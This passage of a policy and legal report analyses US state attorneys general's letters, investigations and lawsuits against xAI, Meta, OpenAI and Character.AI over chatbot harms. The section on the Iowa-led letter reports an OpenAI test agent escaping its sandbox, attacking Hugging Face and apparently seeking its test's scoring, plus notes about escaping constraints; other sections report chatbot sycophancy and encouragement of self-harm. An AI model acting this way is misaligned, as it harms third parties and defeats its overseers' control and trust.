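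The joint letter therefore cannot have caused the limits. Its signers acknowledged that the limits had apparently reduced the number of images, but doubted that they had solved the problem. The signers also complained that xAI had not honored users' requests to remove images, and they didn't want the company simply to put the feature behind a paywall, according to *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a note by the law firm Kelley Drye.

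The attorneys general asked xAI how it would prevent Grok from making nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, delete any that Grok had already made, act against the users responsible, and let people on X stop Grok from editing their content. They wanted these plans "immediately", according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, but, unlike in December, they did not set a date.

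The legal basis was firmer than for either earlier letter. Creating child sexual abuse material is a crime. Michigan, for example, had already made it a crime to spread pornographic deepfakes and given victims the right to sue, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026). From May 2026 a federal law, the Take It Down Act, would also require platforms to remove nonconsensual images on request. Because of that coming requirement, any later improvement in xAI's removals would be hard to credit to the letter. CNHI reported that the European Union was also investigating Grok and that the mother of one of Elon Musk's children was suing xAI over deepfakes of her.

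### Changes at Meta and OpenAI

By September 5, 2025, Meta had introduced controls to stop its chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or inappropriate romance with teenagers, according to WHYY. Inappropriate romance was the main complaint in the August letter, so this is the best candidate for a change that a joint letter helped bring about. But the leak and the senators' questions also came in August, and the leak alone gave Meta a strong reason to act.

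OpenAI's changes more obviously resulted from a lawsuit. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his suicide. OpenAI then announced parental controls and was also working on software to predict a user's age, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). SHOOTonline (2025) reported that the controls would alert parents if the system detected that their child was in "acute distress", a more specific measure than any the attorneys general had requested in their August letter.

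On October 14, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to "verified adults" from December. He said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. Less than 24 hours earlier, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill requiring safeguards for minors on companion chatbots, according to a critic's press release, Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). The plan did not contradict the August letter, which was only about children, but it shows that OpenAI was willing to loosen restrictions within two months of receiving the letter.

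In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report by the newsletter Platformer. The launch came eight months after the December letter had asked companies to adapt conversations to users' ages. Florida had already sued OpenAI by then, and by October private plaintiffs had filed dozens of suits against the company.

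### Two signatures and OpenAI's restructuring

On September 5, 2025, attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, who had both signed the August letter, wrote to OpenAI's board about the same dangers to children. According to WHYY, they cited Raine's death and the Connecticut murder-suicide and wrote, "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work."

The attorneys general of Delaware and California were in a stronger position than the other signers because OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and was trying to restructure. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, so Jennings formally represented everyone, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out. California's attorney general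 supervises charitable assets held in the state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Either attorney general could have gone to court to oppose the restructuring.

This power had produced results before either letter. Jennings opened her review in October 2024, when OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The company dropped that plan in May 2025. In a letter to Bonta's office that month, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged the attorneys general's influence more directly than companies usually do, naming "engagement with your office and that of the Attorney General of Delaware" among the steps before its board's decision.

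OpenAI still needed both offices to accept its new plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a public mission as well as its shareholders. In September, Altman and other senior executives met Bonta to discuss children's safety. According to Insurance Journal, Bonta was encouraged but noted that the pending review gave OpenAI a reason besides user safety to make changes.

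The company signed an agreement with California on October 27, and Delaware announced its own, largely overlapping terms the next day. In return, Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. The California agreement, published by the California Attorney General (2025), contains these safety terms:

- On safety and security, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
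- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI will continue to take "measures to mitigate risks to teens and others".
- Senior company officials will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to moving either headquarters out of California.

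A San Francisco court can settle disputes over the agreement, and neither side can end it alone. None of the three joint letters contains comparable terms that its signers could enforce.

Some of the terms are weaker than they look, though. The agreement mostly protects powers that the safety committee had held since September 2024. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general if it wants to change those powers, but it does not need permission. The clause on teenagers names no particular measure and is vaguer than the December letter's demands. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

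Even so, two attorneys general got more from OpenAI in writing than the August letter had requested. Their power to object to OpenAI's restructuring explains this much better than the wording of their letter. Few other attorneys general could do the same, because they would need a company that depends on a nonprofit in their state and wants something from them. California also took its own legal action against xAI. The state signed neither the December nor the January letter, although 11 of the 13 recipients of the December letter had California addresses.

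### Pressing for changes that no statute requires

One objection to these letters is that officials are using the threat of a lawsuit to obtain rules that no legislature has passed. Kelley Drye writes that attorneys general will use such letters to "effect change" even where they "may not have a clear path for an enforcement action". A company that receives one has no order to challenge in court and must guess the consequences of refusing. If the company's answers are private, voters cannot easily tell what it conceded.

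This objection applies most strongly to the December letter. Some of its demands follow from laws the signers cited, such as Maryland's requirement that companies assess how their online products affect children. But none of those laws requires a company to publish a log of its chatbot's errors or tie its managers' performance reviews to safety. The January letter is much easier to defend because it concerned images already illegal in many states. California law gave Bonta a role in supervising the OpenAI nonprofit, though his agreement with OpenAI may look like a way around Newsom's veto of the chatbot bill two weeks earlier.

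In the attorneys general's favor, legislatures wrote consumer protection laws in general terms so that officials could apply them to new products. A warning also gives a company time, sometimes years, to fix a problem before anyone sues. For example, Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* reports that 37 attorneys general warned insurers in 2017 about fueling the opioid crisis, and that in December 2025 West Virginia sued one of the largest, UnitedHealth, over seemingly related conduct.

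In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Seven of them had signed the August letter, the December letter or both.

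## Joint investigations, lawsuits and bankruptcy filings

Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. New York was already investigating the company on behalf of 42 states, and 15 attorneys general had told it to preserve evidence about a hacking incident. On the day of the suits, 40 attorneys general also filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

### From a demand for documents to a lawsuit

A multistate investigation usually starts when one or a few attorney general offices send a company a civil investigative demand, which New York calls a subpoena. The company can ask a judge to narrow the demand. Other states typically sign confidentiality agreements that let them read what the company hands over, so a small office can take part with very few staff.

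If the states think the company broke the law, they can negotiate a settlement or sue. A settlement usually becomes a court order, and a state can go back to the judge if the company violates it. A state that sues can obtain more documents and question employees under oath, but it has to prove its case under its own law. Joining an investigation doesn't commit an attorney general to settling or suing.

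### New York's subpoena and Iowa's letter

New York served OpenAI with the subpoena on June 12, 2026, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the subpoena covered advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, consumer and health data, minors and older people, deep learning models, sycophancy and company policies. Sycophancy was also a main subject of the December 2025 letter. That letter had 42 signatures, and the coalition investigating OpenAI also has 42 members, but the two groups may not have the same members.

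Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing only days before. A company that wants to sell shares must tell investors about serious legal risks, so the timing probably gave the states some extra leverage, whether or not they planned it. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the states. The investigation was still open in October.

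The Iowa-led letter of August 3 concerned the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an agent powered by two of its most advanced models, with the filters that normally stop models from attempting dangerous cyberattacks switched off. The agent used a software vulnerability to escape the test environment, reached the internet and spent days attacking Hugging Face, taking more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI learned that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. This account comes from the letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), which relied on news reports and Hugging Face's technical report.

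The signers believed that the agent was trying to steal the answers to its own test. But METR, an independent evaluator, later found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

All 15 signers were Republicans. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of material, not to retaliate against whistleblowers, and to stop this type of hacking test until it could show that it had the tests under control. The material included records of any earlier intrusions by its models and any notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves about escaping OpenAI's constraints.

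Iowa's press release, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), makes the letter sound stronger than it was. The signers asked OpenAI to keep documents, not to hand them over or publish them. The request still had some legal effect, because courts can punish a company for destroying evidence when it has reason to expect a lawsuit, and the letter made it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had no such reason.

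The request to stop testing was not binding. Developers run such tests partly to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it, so if OpenAI had stopped altogether, both the company and the states would have known less about its models.

Three weeks later, Alabama's attorney general followed up on the state's concerns by issuing a subpoena about the break-in (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). By the end of October, eight of the 15 signers had sued OpenAI, six in the coordinated suits and two, Florida and Texas, on their own.

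### The eight suits against OpenAI

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on October 14, each in its own state courts. Kris Mayes of Arizona was the only Democrat among their attorneys general. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states have the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

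The states' main claim is that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make people dependent on the chatbot. They say OpenAI only appeared to care about safety, citing its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

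So far the states rely on chat logs, whistleblowers' accounts and other evidence that was already known. Zweifel-Keegan calls this evidence limited in *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP. The states seem to have sued without waiting for the documents that New York's subpoena might produce.

#### Why the states filed separately

The attorneys general filed separately because they wanted to try their cases before local juries, according to Zweifel-Keegan. In federal court, a single judge could have handled all eight cases together before trial. Three states sued outside the county of their state capital: Arkansas in Faulkner County, Nebraska in Buffalo County and West Virginia in Mason County. They may have done so because they expected friendlier juries there.

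OpenAI has already tried to keep Florida's case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling*. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. That ruling doesn't bind the judges in the eight newer cases, but it is a good sign for the states.

Separate suits also have a disadvantage for the attorneys general, because eight judges could order eight different sets of changes to the same chatbot. Supporters of federal preemption complain about this kind of patchwork.

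#### Arizona's five counts

Arizona relies entirely on its consumer protection law. Zweifel-Keegan summarizes its claims as follows:

1. **Deception:** OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings.
2. **Deception by omission:** OpenAI hid its use of sycophancy and humanlike behavior to make users dependent.
3. **Unfairness:** OpenAI designed a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
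4. **Unfairness:** OpenAI offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
5. **Deception:** OpenAI failed to secure its test environments, and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

The first count is probably the easiest to prove. Arizona's consumer fraud law forbids deception whether or not anyone was misled or harmed, so the state would not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It could compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew.

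The third count requires more evidence about the product, including how often it harms people and whether a safer design was feasible. The fifth count fits consumer protection law least well. Hugging Face was the victim of the break-in, and Arizona would have to explain why an incident in an internal test mattered to people deciding whether to use ChatGPT. The state could argue that these people relied on OpenAI's general claims about being careful.

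Other states have added claims under their own laws. Arkansas also alleges negligence, public nuisance, defective design and violations of a state law on children's and teenagers' online privacy. Montana, whose privacy law sets unusually strong limits on features designed to keep minors online, accuses OpenAI of collecting minors' data and precise locations without consent. Iowa emphasizes harm to older residents because such harm can bring higher penalties.

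#### What the states want from the courts

The states want civil penalties, damages, the deletion of data and changes to ChatGPT. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, they also want judges to stop OpenAI's work on self-improving models until the company can guarantee that such models will be aligned with human values. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) attributes this request to only some of the suits.

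A court is unlikely to grant the order in that form. There is no agreed way to show that a model is aligned with human values, so the order could amount to an indefinite ban. Judges also usually fit an order to the violation. If OpenAI misled consumers about safety, a judge could make it correct its claims, pay penalties or add protections for teenagers. The same violation seems a much weaker basis for a county court to decide what research a company in California may do.

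#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI answered that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system could be perfect. It also wanted states to work on policies for the whole AI industry rather than for one company.

All the incidents in the complaints may have happened before August, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. A week before they sued, the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. If the protections work, OpenAI would have a good argument against further court-ordered changes, but it could still owe penalties for its earlier conduct.

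The newsletter Platformer expected OpenAI to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech, and that the people who were harmed were already in crisis. The free speech argument does little against Arizona's first count, because the Constitution doesn't protect false advertising. It could matter much more if a state asks a judge to control what ChatGPT tells its users. The argument that people were already in crisis is strongest against claims such as Arkansas's negligence count, where the state must prove that OpenAI caused the harm.

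As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on the merits of any of the eight suits. On the day the states sued, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. Texas sued OpenAI on October 23, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, and California did so in November. Including Florida, at least 11 states have sued the company.

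### The Meta cases as a model

The suits against OpenAI came after 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 for designing its social media platforms to be addictive to children. Meta settled with nearly every state in August 2026, after a trial had begun. Fortune reported that the settlement was worth up to $18 billion and that Meta agreed to add stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram.

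New Mexico's separate case is closer to what the eight states are attempting. The state persuaded a local jury that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing that they weren't. The jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties, and in August a judge ordered $567 million in relief other than penalties, for a total of $942 million, according to Platformer. A small state can therefore win a large sum with a claim much like Arizona's first count.

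Section 230 should also be less of an obstacle to the states in a case against OpenAI than in one against Meta. It protects social media companies from liability for what other people post, but ChatGPT writes its own answers.

But the Meta cases also took a long time. Attorneys general announced their investigation of Instagram in November 2021, sued almost two years later and settled almost three years after that. The eight states have moved much faster against OpenAI, and may have less evidence as a result. Meta's internal documents were important evidence of what the company knew, and the states suing OpenAI will need similar evidence.

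### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the bankruptcy court. Several states had been investigating the company since the 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide and had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

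Character.AI held people's private conversations about their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, and it was looking for a buyer. The attorneys general wanted any sale to include protections for children and for users' privacy, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had recently voluntarily restricted what minors could do on its service, but the attorneys general worried that a new owner could lift the restrictions. They also described chatbots that had posed as licensed professionals and encouraged children to use drugs, commit crimes and hide things from their parents, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

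The notice did not ask the judge to block a sale, but the states reserved the right to ask later. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

Bankruptcy law gives such an objection some force. A bankrupt company whose privacy policy promised not to transfer personal information can usually sell that information only after the court has appointed a privacy ombudsman and held a hearing. The judge must also find that nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws, including state privacy and consumer protection laws. This safeguard is much weaker if the policy allowed the company to transfer data in a sale, as many policies do.

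In early December a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. The service will keep running and users' data will transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

Minors' data was one of the attorneys general's main concerns, and their filings probably contributed to its exclusion from the sale. A buyer also had good reason not to want minors' accounts, because Character.AI had already restricted minors' access and faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users. The filings apparently had less effect for adults, whose chats are still part of the sale.

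The court has not yet approved the sale and could attach conditions, such as limits on how the buyer uses adults' conversations or a ban on reopening the service to children. Leaving the minors' data out of the sale doesn't delete it, so somebody also has to decide what happens to it. Some children will have given a false age when they signed up, and the exclusion will protect them only if the company identifies their accounts.

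### Why many sign and few sue

The number of attorneys general involved falls sharply when they move from signing and investigating to suing:

| Joint action | Date | Attorneys general | Democrats / Republicans / territories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on chatbots and children | August 2025 | 44 | 18 / 24 / 2 |
| New York-led investigation of OpenAI | June 2026 | 42 | not known |
| Iowa-led letter to OpenAI | August 2026 | 15 | 0 / 15 / 0 |
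| Notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy | October 14, 2026 | 40 | 21 / 19 / 0 |
| Coordinated suits against OpenAI | October 14, 2026 | 8 | 1 / 7 / 0 |

The two actions of October 14 make the difference especially clear. Only Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas and West Virginia took part in both.

One explanation is staff time. An office can sign a notice in a day and join an investigation without doing much of the work, but a lawsuit can occupy its lawyers for years. The lawsuits against OpenAI fit this explanation. The three most populous states, California, Texas and Florida, each sued alone, while the eight that share lawyers are mostly small. Sharing lawyers probably made it possible for offices like Idaho's and Montana's to sue.

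Seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans, but party explains less than this might suggest. Republicans organized the August letter among themselves, and six of its signers then sued together, so party clearly affects whom an attorney general works with. But slightly more Democrats than Republicans signed the Character.AI notice, and every Democratic attorney general had asked Congress in September for much stricter AI regulation. The fact that most Democrats had not sued OpenAI by early December doesn't mean they were more lenient toward it.

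Differences in state law affect what a state can claim and how much money it can win. They can't explain why so few states sued, because the other states could have brought a claim much like Arizona's first count.

Timing probably explains much of the remaining gap. States in the New York-led investigation have reason to wait for OpenAI's documents, which could give them a stronger case or a better settlement. The eight states that sued early may have wanted to get their cases before local juries first. If other states are waiting for evidence, more should sue once the investigation ends, unless OpenAI settles with them.
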